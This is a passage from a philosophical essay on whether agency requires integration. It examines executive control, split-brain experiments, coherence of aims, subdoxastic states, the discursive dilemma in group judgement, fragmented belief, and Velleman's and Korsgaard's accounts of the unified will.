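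This answer works well for driving but less well for an idle habit, such as twisting a strand of hair while reading. The executive system is busy with the book and may be connected with the hand only in that it could stop the movement. If being able to stop a movement is enough to make it an action, then breathing would seem to be an action at every moment, because we can usually hold our breath. Yet Bianchi lists passive breathing among the things that merely happen in us. If an action requires more than that, then twisting one's hair isn't something one does, which is hard to believe. Bianchi still needs to say how much executive involvement an action requires. Bianchi leaves the cases of talking in one's sleep and actions in pathological states to empirical research.

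Plants are a problem only if the condition applies to all agents. Tyler Burge, in a 2009 paper on primitive agency, points out that photosynthesis takes place equally in the individual cells of a plant, with no central system to coordinate them. Bianchi cites this to show that not every complex organism has an executive system or an equivalent, and limits the condition to agents that do. There is good evidence for an equivalent in some birds and in crocodilians. But Burge also counts the swimming of a paramecium as agency. A paramecium is a single cell with no nervous system, though its cilia beat in a coordinated way. If he is right, some whole organisms act without executive control, so a requirement on all agents can't define integration as integration by an executive system. Bianchi's claim about humans is unaffected. A requirement on all agents could at most demand some kind of coordination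 across the whole organism, and leave biologists to find out what provides it in each species. It is also unclear whether Bianchi's condition applies to Hyman's own spider, because Bianchi does not say whether spiders have anything equivalent to an executive system.

Groups also differ in whether they have a part that controls the whole. A university has a rectorate and a company has a board, and these may do for the group roughly what an executive system does for an animal. An anarchist commune may have no such part. Bianchi says that if a commune can act as one agent, its actions need a different explanation, and healso counts it in the account's favour that it distinguishes hierarchical agents from the rest. The drawback is that Hyman's model no longer gives one explanation for spiders, people and institutions.

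There is also an old complaint that an executive system is a little man in the head. If a person guides her search only because something inside her guides it, we have to ask what guides that, and so on without end. According to Bianchi, this was one of the main reasons scientists rejected the idea of a central executive until about twenty years ago. Buehler's answer, which does stop the regress, is that the system lacks the capacities it has to explain. The person looks for a robin. The processes that make this possible, such as keeping a representation active or suppressing a noise, are each much simpler than she is, and none of them amounts to looking for a robin.

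Another worry is that the revised account describes control of the whole by one of its parts. Hyman used the example of a university to warn against treating one part as the spokesman for the whole, and Bianchi grants that the executive system plays a more important role than the others. The worry is more serious when the executive system lacks access to the other systems.

### When surgeons cut the main connection

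Surgeons have occasionally treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. The right hemisphere receives visual information from the left half of the visual field and mainly controls the left hand, and the left hemisphere does the reverse. In most people the left hemisphere also controls speech. After the operation, one hemisphere can have information that the other lacks. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient, Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after researchers flashed "Texas" in the left half of his visual field. He couldn't say why he had drawn it.

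Researchers in the 1960s concluded that such patients might have two separate minds. But outside the laboratory they behave much like anyone else and say they feel unchanged. Unlike the delivery robot, each of them was certainly an agent to begin with.

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested the classic account with two patients whose brain scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* (Jarrett, 2017) describes the study's five experiments. In each, shapes or pictures appeared on one or both sides of a screen, and the patients had to locate, identify or compare them. They answered aloud or with the left or right hand. On the classic account, a patient should be able to respond to something on the left only with the left hand, and to something on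 the right only with the right hand or in words.

The patients could not compare shapes across the two halves of the visual field, as earlier researchers had found. But they noticed when something appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they responded with the left hand, the right hand or speech. Their accuracy depended on which side the picture was on, but not on how they responded. This was also true when they were highly confident of their answers, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign that they were conscious of what they had seen. In a review published the same year, *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited*, Pinto and two colleagues described such a patient as a single conscious agent with split perception.

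If they are right, perception is split in two, but whatever either part registers can guide the whole body, as a defender of control by the whole would hope. The critics do not think the experiments establish this. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) offer three other explanations in *Unifying control over the body*.

One explanation is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere causes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that gives the other hemisphere a clue. In 1971, Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed numbers from 2 to 9 to the left visual field of a patient called LB. He named them correctly, but took longer for larger numbers. He said he had been counting silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Another explanation is that each hemisphere can guide either arm in simple pointing tasks, so when a patient points with her right hand to something on the left, the right hemisphere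 may be in control throughout. The last is that rough information about location crosses through deeper parts of the brain, which the surgeons leave intact.

Another patient, JW, shows how easily an observer can mistake two controllers for one. When he saw "arrow" on one side and "bow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never the food. The hemispheres seem to have used the same hand in turn, with nothing combining the two words.

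Pinto and colleagues reply that cross-cueing should take time, and that their patient was not significantly slower to indicate a location with the hand on the opposite side. Volz and colleagues answer that patients have many years to become fast at cross-cueing, and that one hemisphere controlling both arms would cause no delay. This is a reasonable answer for pointing, but control of both arms can't explain correct spoken answers about things on the left, so there Volz and colleagues have to rely on one of the other explanations. They fairly object that Pinto and colleagues did not report reaction times for the spoken answers, which would have been the best evidence on the point. The two sides also describe the results differently. Pinto and colleagues report that their patients could identify a stimulus with every type of response, while Volz and colleagues say that when the stimulus and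 the response were on opposite sides, the patient could report where something was but not what it was.

*Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of DDC, one of the two patients, reports that he was very poor at matching two stimuli on opposite sides of the point he was looking at, though he felt confident that he was doing well. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to proceed deliberately, one step at a time. The researchers suggest that the brain has a fast, automatic route for combining the two sides, which the operation removes, and a slow, conscious one, which survives. This would fit Bianchi's view, because the surviving route would be the one that requires executive control. But a patient who was giving himself cues would also have to work slowly, step by step.

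In a 2020 review written by researchers from both sides, de Haan and colleagues conclude that perception in these patients is largely split, but that the patients can select and control their responses in a unified way under certain conditions. They agree that this doesn't settle whether there is one agent or two. There might be two agents that coordinate their behaviour, or one agent that controls the whole body and experiences an unintegrated stream of information, like someone watching a film whose sound is out of step with the picture.

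### What one centimetre of fibres can do

The newest experiments support the critics. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre at the back. In one test, a researcher touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on the same hand or the other one. In another, the patient had to name an object she could feel in her left hand but not see.

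| Patient | Corpus callosum | Place indicated on the same hand | Place indicated on the other hand | Objects in the left hand named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

TJ correctly indicated with her left thumb where the researcher had touched her left hand, so she could feel the touch. But when she held an object in that hand and had to name it, she said she felt nothing. The researchers stopped this test after one attempt to spare her frustration.

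Bekir and colleagues conclude that there is no behavioural evidence of unified control after a complete cut. This is hard to dispute for TJ's sense of touch, but the other numbers are small. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, where guessing would have given one. Bekir and colleagues counted this as a failure because it narrowly missed statistical significance, but that does not prove that nothing crossed over. He also followed spoken instructions about equally well with either hand. The tests also differed from Pinto's. In the main visual test, patients had to say how many fingers the researcher was holding up, not point to where something was, and location seems to cross between the hemispheres most easily. De Haan and colleagues also mention a study of touch that did not find complete separation, in which patients were about 80% correct when they judged whether objects in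 their two hands were the same.

BT's results surprised the researchers more, because they had expected the remaining fibres to carry only visual information. The back of the corpus callosum connects the visual areas. But he showed no disconnection on any test, including those of touch and language. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found the same thing in brain scans. They measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. Patients with a partial cut kept widespread connectivity between the hemispheres, while patients with a complete cut had lost most of the usual pattern.

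The amount of wiring is therefore a poor measure of integration. Nearly all of BT's corpus callosum is gone, yet he performs on these tests as if he had all of it. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold, and that his brain could reorganise itself around the remaining fibres because there were just enough of them. They tested him about six years after surgery, which left plenty of time for reorganisation. Another patient with part of the same region intact did show some disconnection, perhaps because less of it remained or because the tests took place sooner after surgery. Even if a brain needs a minimum amount of connection to work as one system, it wouldn't follow that an agent needs a minimum amount of integration.

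Scans can also suggest integration where there is none. An abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated after a complete cut, even though the patients' behaviour showed that information was not getting across. Two regions can be active together because they receive the same input. To investigate this, the researchers scanned eight patients, six with a complete cut and two with a partial one, both at rest and while they watched a film for 15 minutes. In another abstract, from the society's 2025 meeting, researchers simulated cuts in data from healthy brains and found that the deeper connections alone could not support widespread cooperation between the hemispheres. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a study of patients after the operation, gives these connections a larger role and suggests that they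 explain why a few networks still span both hemispheres. Researchers agree that these connections survive the operation but disagree about how much passes through them.

### How much control, and by how much of the system?

Whatever the outcome of these disputes, some versions of the integration requirement are too strong. TJ is an agent if anyone is, yet she can't name what she is holding in her left hand. So not everything that one of an agent's capacities registers has to be available to all the others.

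A defender of control by the whole can accept this and say that only the control of action needs to be unified, but the patients make that claim hard to defend too. Michael Miller, a neuroscientist at UC Santa Barbara, describes a patient with a comb in her left hand. She can't say what it is, but if a researcher asks her to use it, she runs it through her hair. It would be absurd to say that a subsystem combed her hair and she didn't. She recognised the comb by touch, understood what it was for and used it properly, yet on the classic account she did all of this without the hemisphere that she speaks with. This satisfies Hyman's original condition, because motor and cognitive systems worked together, but only about half of each was involved.

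Split-brain patients are a bigger problem for Bianchi's version, because it refers to "the executive system" and these patients may have more than one. Volz and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which split-brain patients remembered two visual sequences at once, one on each side, which people with intact brains could not do. In another experiment, from 1994, patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was spread across both sides of the visual field, while healthy people gained nothing from this. Bianchi assigns memory for a task and the control of attention to the executive system, and in these patients each hemisphere seems to perform these functions separately. However, De Haan and colleagues list other studies in which cues that direct attention worked across both hemispheres.

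If there are two executive systems, Bianchi could say that control by either of them is enough to make an action the patient's own. That gives the right result about the comb, but it gives up the idea that the whole must be in control. Alternatively, Bianchi could say that the patient now contains two agents, each with its own executive system. This keeps the link between agents and unified control, but it seems to leave nobody who is the patient, and it is hard to reconcile with how ordinary her life is. There are also intermediate positions. De Haan and colleagues mention philosophers who think that two agents in one brain could share some experiences and decisions but not others, and some who doubt that the number of agents has to be a whole number.

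They also propose an experiment that would bear on this question. A researcher would ask the patient to choose freely among four options and indicate her choice by imagining something specific, then use a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Because the patient wouldn't have to move or speak, neither hemisphere could take over the other's hand. Two independent agents choosing at random would agree only about a quarter of the time. If the hemispheres agreed no more often than that, it would be hard to maintain that a single agent was choosing. Constant agreement would be harder to interpret, because the deeper connections might carry the choice from one hemisphere to the other. The researchers would then have to decide whether two agents were communicating or a single agent had chosen.

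## Integration as consistency of beliefs and aims

A system can be under unified control and still defeat its own purposes. Someone with an uninjured brain and a working executive system can save for a house all week and gamble the money away on Saturday. Some philosophers therefore look for integration in a system's representations, the internal states that stand for the way things are or the way the system is to make them. In people, these are beliefs and aims.

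On this reading, integration has two requirements. A system's representations must be available to one another, so that information it picks up for one purpose can serve another. They must also be consistent, so that its beliefs don't contradict each other and its aims don't lead it to undo its own work. A system can meet one requirement without the other. A gambler who thinks about the house he is saving for as he places his bet has the relevant aim available but acts against it. A man who walks past the shop without remembering that he is out of milk has no inconsistent beliefs, but his knowledge about the milk wasn't available when he needed it.

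### Aims that undo each other's work

Shea argues that an agent has to weigh its goals against one another in a fairly stable way. His example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat but doesn't gorge herself, because she also wants her friends to think well of her. Suppose that on Monday she would give up two good dinners for an evening with influential friends, and on Tuesday she would give up the evening for one dinner. If she makes both trades, she ends up a dinner short and has gained nothing. Each choice was the best one by her priorities that day, so better planning on either day wouldn't have helped. Shea calls behaviour like this self-undermining, and he thinks a system prone to it will struggle to achieve any goal, however well it calculates at a given moment.

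A system with only one goal, such as a thermostat with a single target temperature, does not risk undermining one goal by pursuing another. But suppose a room has a heater set to run below 21 degrees and a separate air conditioner set to run above 19. Between 19 and 21 degrees, both run at once and work against each other, although each would work correctly if tested alone. Shea argues more generally that as a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex, one of its outputs is more likely to undermine what it was aiming at with another. More sophisticated systems therefore have a greater need for mechanisms that keep their goals compatible.

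Shea accepts that better ways of pursuing goals already produce some coherence. For example, a single controller that scored every combination of heating and cooling for comfort and cost would never run the two machines against each other. Coherence still needs separate mention, however. The woman who trades dinners for evenings may also score all her options on a single scale, but that scale changes overnight, and a test of how well she plans on any one day would miss the change.

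Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise Shea as holding that an agent needs representations that are in some sense coherent and a mechanism for keeping them so, which makes coherence a necessary condition for agency. But Shea also treats agency as a matter of degree, describing better mechanisms for unity of purpose as making a system "more agentive".

The argument better supports the claim about degree. It shows that a system with unstable priorities achieves less, but such a system, like the disconnected delivery robot, might just be a poor agent. Shea has a good answer to anyone who defines agency as the capacity to pursue and achieve goals, as AI researchers often do. On that definition, whatever damages the capacity also damages agency. The answer won't persuade someone who thinks an agent is something that things can be up to. What the woman at the buffet does could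 be up to her on both days, even if she does it badly.

### Information that only one process can use

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that a state can carry information and help shape what we think without being a belief, if it is cut off from the rest of our reasoning. He calls such states subdoxastic.

Native speakers can tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical, but they usually can't say how they know. Presumably some mechanism in them stores information about the grammar of their language. In an experiment on depth perception, Julesz showed each of a person's eyes a copy of the same random dot pattern. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The viewers' visual systems must have registered the difference between the two images, but the viewers had no idea why some dots looked closer.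 Hess showed men two photographs of a girl that were almost identical, but her pupils were larger in one. The men regularly found her more attractive in that one, and most couldn't point to any difference.

Stich thinks it intuitively obvious that these states are not beliefs, and he offers two explanations. We can normally report what we believe if someone asks, and our beliefs can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones, a feature he calls inferential integration. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe that the rule does belong to English, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is merely stored in the mechanism she uses to understand speech, she won't draw that conclusion, even though the rule may affect how she hears every sentence.

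The photographs show why Stich needs inferential integration as well as conscious access. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, just as we can recall a grandmother's maiden name when asked. Stich replies that asking about the pupils would have produced a new belief, whereas asking about the name brings an existing one to mind. He bases this on what the men fail to infer before they are asked. A man who believed that both the girl's pupils and her earlobes were enlarged could conclude that several of her features were. A man who believes this only of the earlobes, and whose visual system has merely registered the pupils, is unlikely to reach that conclusion.

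Gilbert Harman had defended a view that would abolish the distinction. He argued that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onward, and that we use the states involved as we use beliefs in inference, which is some reason to call them beliefs. Stich agrees that perceptual processes may turn out to resemble ordinary reasoning, but he denies that only beliefs can take part in inference. He also thinks the dispute is more than verbal, because if we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones that a person can report and use in reasoning about anything.

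Stich's paper is about belief, but the standard theory of action connects belief to agency. If acting intentionally requires beliefs, and beliefs must be able to combine freely, then a system whose information was all confined to separate processes could not act intentionally. This argument for integration does not rely on integration being useful. But it doesn't cover simpler kinds of agent, and a spider may be such an agent even if it uses what it knows about vibrations only to catch prey.

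A critic can also question whether our own beliefs are as well integrated as Stich supposes. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states we express in words are less sophisticated than they seem, and that states we can't express are more sophisticated. It concludes that both kinds look like equally good candidates for being beliefs. Stich allowed for some of this, since he knew that people don't draw every inference they could. He required only that a belief have a vast number of potential connections with others. But under that requirement, a state could go unused in the very situation where it mattered and still count as a belief.

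### Three consistent members and an inconsistent group

We can examine the problem of consistency exactly by looking at committees. Suppose three people have to judge whether p is true, whether q is true, and whether both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent, but if the group adopts the majority view on each proposition, it accepts p, accepts q, and denies that both are true.

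Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. If p means that there was a valid contract and q means that the defendant's conduct broke it, the law makes her liable only if both are true. The court finds her not liable if the judges vote on liability directly, but liable if they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. They describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works, and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though each premise has a two-to-one majority.

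The majority is not to blame, because List and Pettit prove that a whole family of other procedures has the same defect. Suppose a group has at least two members, and the propositions before it include p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q". An aggregation function takes every member's set of judgements and returns one set for the group. List and Pettit impose three conditions on it:

- *Universal domain*: the function accepts every possible combination of members' judgements, provided each member's own set is rational.
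- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A rational set of judgements is complete (it includes each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes every proposition under consideration that follows from the others in the set). According to the theorem, no aggregation function that meets the three conditions always gives the group a rational set.

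The proof starts from the table, where two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it, so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure forces it to accept "p and q" as well as the negation, which is inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "p and q", because it does not accept the negation. This violates deductive closure, because p follows from "p and q" and the group does not accept p.

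For larger groups with an odd number of members, we can add people in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the argument still works. If the number is even, half can accept "p and q" and half can accept its negation, so the group must treat two contradictory propositions alike.

### What a group has to give up

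List and Pettit conclude that a group can be reliably rational only if it becomes less responsive to its members or settles for less than full rationality. It can restrict the combinations of views it faces, perhaps by encouraging discussion until its members' views line up. Majority voting gives consistent results if the number of members is odd and they can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle is on the winning side of every vote, so the group's views match hers, which are consistent. The three members in the table can't form such a row because each is alone on one question, so all three would have to stand at an end.

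A group can also give one person the authority to decide, or require more than a simple majority. List and Pettit report that a group with k questions to settle will avoid inconsistency if it accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do. The table has three questions, so a proposition needs the support of more than two-thirds of the members, which for three people means all of them. They aren't unanimous on any of the questions, so the group would have no view on p, on q, or on both together.

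The most natural solution is to give some questions priority. The group votes on p and on q, then accepts whatever follows from the results, even though most of its members reject "p and q". In the workplace example, the group would accept a sacrifice that every worker opposes. Its judgement on the sacrifice is not a summary of its members' judgements, which is one reason to treat that judgement as the group's own.

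A purposive group also has to keep its judgements consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase spending on defence. When it considers cuts to other services in September, it has to accept what its earlier votes imply or revise them. Pettit calls this collectivising reason, and on his account a collection of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group.

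Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, sees a puzzle here. Undertaking to reason together looks like something only an agent could do, but the group isn't supposed to be an agent until it has done it. One possible reply is that the members undertake it. Three people can each agree to a voting procedure before there is any group agent, just as two people can agree to marry before there is a married couple. This explains how the procedure begins, but the members also have to keep to it when they disagree with the result. Under the premise-based procedure, member 2 can get the result he believes in by voting against p, even though he believes p. The group then rejects p, and therefore "p and q", so its judgements remain consistent even though its rejection of p depends on an insincere vote.

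List and Pettit assume that a group with purposes needs consistent judgements, since contradictory judgements could hardly guide action, and they ask what the group must do to achieve consistency. The theorem does not prove that agents must be consistent. Consistency also does not guarantee that the group is an agent. If one director decides everything, the group's judgements are as consistent as hers, but it is doubtful that any agent besides her is acting.

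The dilemma shows that testing each part of a system for consistency can't establish that the whole is consistent, because the conflict appears only when the parts' judgements are combined. The theorem is less of a threat to a single brain. Anonymity is attractive in a committee because its members deserve equal treatment, but that reason doesn't apply to eyes and ears. A brain can give vision more weight than hearing when locating a sound, and change the weighting in the dark.

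### One mind with several maps

People have no formal constitution to keep their beliefs consistent, and their beliefs often conflict. The philosopher David Lewis admitted in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were fragmented, and that the whole body of them "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

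Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, spells out the behaviour that would fit this description. When Lewis is on Nassau Street and someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street. When he is on the train, he points along the tracks. He never gives up on directions or chooses them at random, as someone who believed in a geometrically impossible town would. Egan therefore thinks it would be a mistake to represent him as having one big inconsistent set of beliefs. Instead, Lewis has two consistent maps, which he uses in different places. The street and the railway both run east–west on one map and north–south on the other.

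In other cases, people fail to recall information they have when they need it, even though their beliefs don't contradict each other. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when the power went out, and he went upstairs to check his email on a computer that used the same power supply, although he knew that computers need electricity. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) describes Jack, who can't say who lives in apartment 23-H but, when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, answers at once that she's the person in 23-H. He can recall the connection from her name but not from the apartment number, just as someone with an ordinary phone book can easily find a number from a name but not a name from a number.

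Elga and Rayo represent such people with an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation, such as being asked for a name, with the information that is available in it. In the more exact version, row *c* contains a probability function P*c*, and the rational choice in that situation is the act *a* with the highest expected utility according to that row:

EU*c*(*a*) = Σ P*c*(*w*) × *u*(*a*, *w*)

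Here *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, and *u*(*a*, *w*) is how good the result of *a* would be if *w* were the case. Ordinary decision theory uses one probability function for everything a person does at a given time. Elga and Rayo allow a different one for each row, so Jack can be rational both when he addresses a letter to Beatrice and when he knocks on her door without knowing whom to greet.

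A person may even use two separate fragments of information at once. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which a man plays chess superbly while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people at the next board. Schwarz, who discusses chess players who overlook an easy checkmate, finds models of this kind promising but calls the picture of information stored in separate fragments a crude simplification.

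These cases refute any requirement that an agent's beliefs all be consistent and always available, since Lewis was an agent both on the train and on the street. A defender might instead apply the requirement within each fragment, because each of Lewis's maps is consistent by itself. But Egan, like Elga and Rayo, warns against dividing a mind too finely. If we allow a separate fragment for every occasion, we can find consistent beliefs behind any behaviour, and the model no longer explains anything. Even the heating and the air conditioner would meet the requirement, with one fragment each. Elga and Rayo suggest balancing how much of a person's behaviour a model covers against how systematically it describes that behaviour. This is sensible advice for building models, but it leaves room for disagreement about how many fragments a person has.

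Egan also doubts that complete unity is always better. If someone forms certain beliefs unreliably, keeping them in a separate fragment can stop them from corrupting the person's other beliefs. A student whose philosophy seminar has persuaded her that nothing causes anything can defend the view in class and still rely on causes when she plays billiards. Nobody needs to recall the streets of Baltimore while driving around New Brunswick. So a conflict between two beliefs, or a failure to use one, may be a sign that the mind is managing its limits well.

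### A tendency to repair conflicts

The best reply for a defender of integration is to require a tendency to repair conflicts when they matter, instead of consistency. Shea's position fits this reply, because he thinks substantial incoherence is normal in human action and emphasizes mechanisms that reduce it. Rayo and Elga defend a similar standard for rationality in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. On their theory, rational people often have to think in ways that make their minds more unified, but they don't have to see every logical consequence of what they believe. They can also decide what to think about next by its expected utility, so a man who will never return to Princeton can reasonably leave his two conflicting maps of it as they are.

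*Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) resists a more demanding standard, which a person meets only if new information spreads everywhere in her mind. It suggests instead that she does better the more widely the information spreads. Applied to agency, this would mean that Lewis lost little by having two maps, provided he could combine them when he needed to.

We could test for such a tendency. Suppose an experimenter asks Lewis which way is north, once on Nassau Street and once on the train, and gets incompatible answers. She then asks him to draw the street and the railway on one sheet of paper. If he notices the conflict, he will have to change one of his beliefs. A week later, she repeats the questions in the original places, without the drawing. If his answers are now compatible, the correction has lasted and extends to the situations where he uses the information. If he goes back to his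 old answers, he resolved the conflict only for the drawing.

This experiment has the same flaw as the example of the robot whose engineer typed the camera's output into its planner. The experimenter brought the two maps together, so she did part of the work herself. She should also watch what Lewis does when nobody prompts him. He might set out from the station, arrive somewhere unexpected, and work out for himself that one of his maps is wrong.

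How an agent resolves a conflict between beliefs also matters. Egan thinks a good response is to compare the evidence for each belief and drop the one with less support. A system that always deleted the older of two conflicting entries would become consistent, but it would often delete the true one. Consistency is also not sufficient for agency, since an ordinary database can reject any entry that contradicts its existing ones without being an agent.

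Failing the test isn't always a fault either, because some fragmentation is useful. A fair test has to use a conflict that leaves the system worse off by its own standards and that it could easily resolve. The woman at the buffet would pass if she noticed the missing dinner and settled on a price for her evenings. The heating and the air conditioner waste power by working against each other while the temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees, and neither machine detects the waste, which is a reason to deny that they form a single agent.

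The test can therefore be used to compare systems that face the same kind of conflict, which is what Shea's claim about degree requires. It is much less useful for deciding which systems are agents. A spider with few aims may never face a conflict between them, so it would pass the test as trivially as the single thermostat does. At the other extreme, Egan asks how fragmented a single thinking, acting subject can be, and admits that he doesn't know where the boundary is. The only clear cases he can think of come from science fiction, such as a body with one agent in charge during the day and another at night. If the two never corrected each other's beliefs or plans, we would have good reason to deny that the body had a single agent. There could still be agency in it, since each of the two might run its half of the day perfectly well.

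## Integration as unity of the will and over time

Someone's beliefs and aims can fit together perfectly and still move him without his taking part. The philosopher J. David Velleman gives an example in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). A man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. His remarks grow sharper, the friend answers in kind, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over several weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his remarks. Some part of him wanted the break, and his remarks were a good way to get it, but he could reasonably say that his resentment had been speaking, not him.

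### Velleman's missing agent

On the standard theory, beliefs and desires cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. Velleman objects that nobody does anything in this story, because the person is only the place where the events occur. His problem, as quoted in *Agency and Alienation*, was "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". He looked for a mental state that does what we think of the agent as doing, which is to consider several motives and add her own force to one of them. He didn't want to add a self that intervenes in the mind from outside.

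Frankfurt proposed that an addict who hates his addiction is a bystander to his craving, but would be taking part if he wanted the craving to move him. Gary Watson pointed out that a person can feel as detached from that further desire as from the craving itself. He suggested looking at what the person values instead, and Velleman answered that people can be alienated from their values too. For example, a woman whose parents taught her that rest is sinful may still disapprove of herself for resting every Sunday, yet regard the disapproval as a leftover from her childhood.

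Velleman argues that whenever a person reviews one of her motives, something drives the review, so the agent's role can't belong to any motive that she could review and disown. He thinks that only the desire to act in accordance with reasons qualifies. Suppose a woman wants another coffee but also wants to catch her bus. She asks which desire gives her the better reason to act, and her desire to act for reasons adds its force to that one. If she then asks why she should care about reasons, she is asking for a reason, so the same desire is still driving her.

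In Velleman's account, one motive joins a person's other motives by determining which of them will move her. This motive played no part in the quarrel, because the man never considered whether his grievances were a reason to end the friendship.

The proposal is ambiguous, though, between a desire to act for *some* reason and a desire to act for the *best* reason. No agent could lose the first desire, but it can't settle the choice between the coffee and the bus, since she has a reason for each. The second could settle it, but people can lose that desire and go on acting. Someone in despair may know she ought to see a doctor but not care, and watch television instead.

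Elsewhere, Velleman relies on a desire for self-understanding. As Ward describes the view, an agent is a system driven to act in ways that make sense to itself. Velleman's earlier book *Practical Reflection* (1989) gives the example of someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly can't remember why, and stops to think. It is hard to imagine a person losing this desire altogether, and it can favour one option over another. But a person who follows it doesn't always seem to be in charge of what she does. A student who knows she is lazy would find it intelligible to stay in bed on the morning of an exam, yet she seems to take charge if she does the less predictable thing and drags herself out of bed. Velleman could reply that her ambition also helps her make sense of what she does, but then he has to explain why it counts for more than her laziness.

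*Agency and Alienation* argues that we should abandon the standard theory instead of adding to it, and look for the agent's place in the world she inhabits rather than for an agent among her mental states. This would rule out every attempt to explain agency by how mental states are joined. But the view is hard to apply to the quarrel. A man who had thought it over and decided to end the friendship could have sat at the same table and said the same words. The obvious difference between the two men is how their motives were related.

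Presumably neither a cat stalking a bird nor a one-year-old has a desire that concerns reasons, so both fail Velleman's condition. He can accept this because he is explaining human action at its fullest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* similarly separates full-fledged action from "mere activity". But Velleman's condition then does not rule out that the cat is an agent in the sense in which a spider may be one.

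### Korsgaard's comparison with a city

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard looks for unity in the whole person instead of in a single motive. In *Self-constitution* (2009), she holds that a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole and not from a force at work in them. Her argument goes back to a 1999 article, *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, which appeared in Spanish as *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (2022).

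Korsgaard begins by criticizing the familiar picture of reason and passion as two forces competing for control. If the stronger force simply wins, she asks, how do actions differ from blushes and twitches? Saying that the person chooses between the forces leaves it unclear who is choosing, or on what principle, if the person is neither reason nor passion.

Plato's *Republic* offers a better picture, because it gives the parts different jobs. His ideal city has rulers who make decisions, auxiliaries who enforce them, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants who provide for the city's needs. The soul has three corresponding parts. When a thirsty person refuses a drink that she thinks will harm her, her appetite moves her to drink and her reason holds her back. Korsgaard notes that both parts are at work even without a conflict, since a thirsty person who does drink has agreed to act on her thirst.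 The third part, spirit, shows itself in anger and usually sides with reason. So in a deliberate action, appetite first makes a proposal, reason then accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision.

A city's constitution lays down who performs each stage of an action, which makes the result something the city does. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if the attacker is a soldier acting under the direction of Sparta's rulers. In a civil war, the factions still act, but the city as a whole does not. Korsgaard concludes that a person likewise acts only when her movement comes from her own constitution, which joins appetite, reason and spirit. Reason has the final say because the person identifies with her whole constitution, which gives reason that authority, and not because she is identical with her reason.

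Unlike the disconnected delivery robot, the civil war example starts with a clear agent, at least for anyone who grants that cities act, and removes little except the connections between its parts. But the argument applies to people only if inner conflict can leave a person as incapable of acting as a city in a civil war, and that needs a separate argument.

### Choosing without a principle

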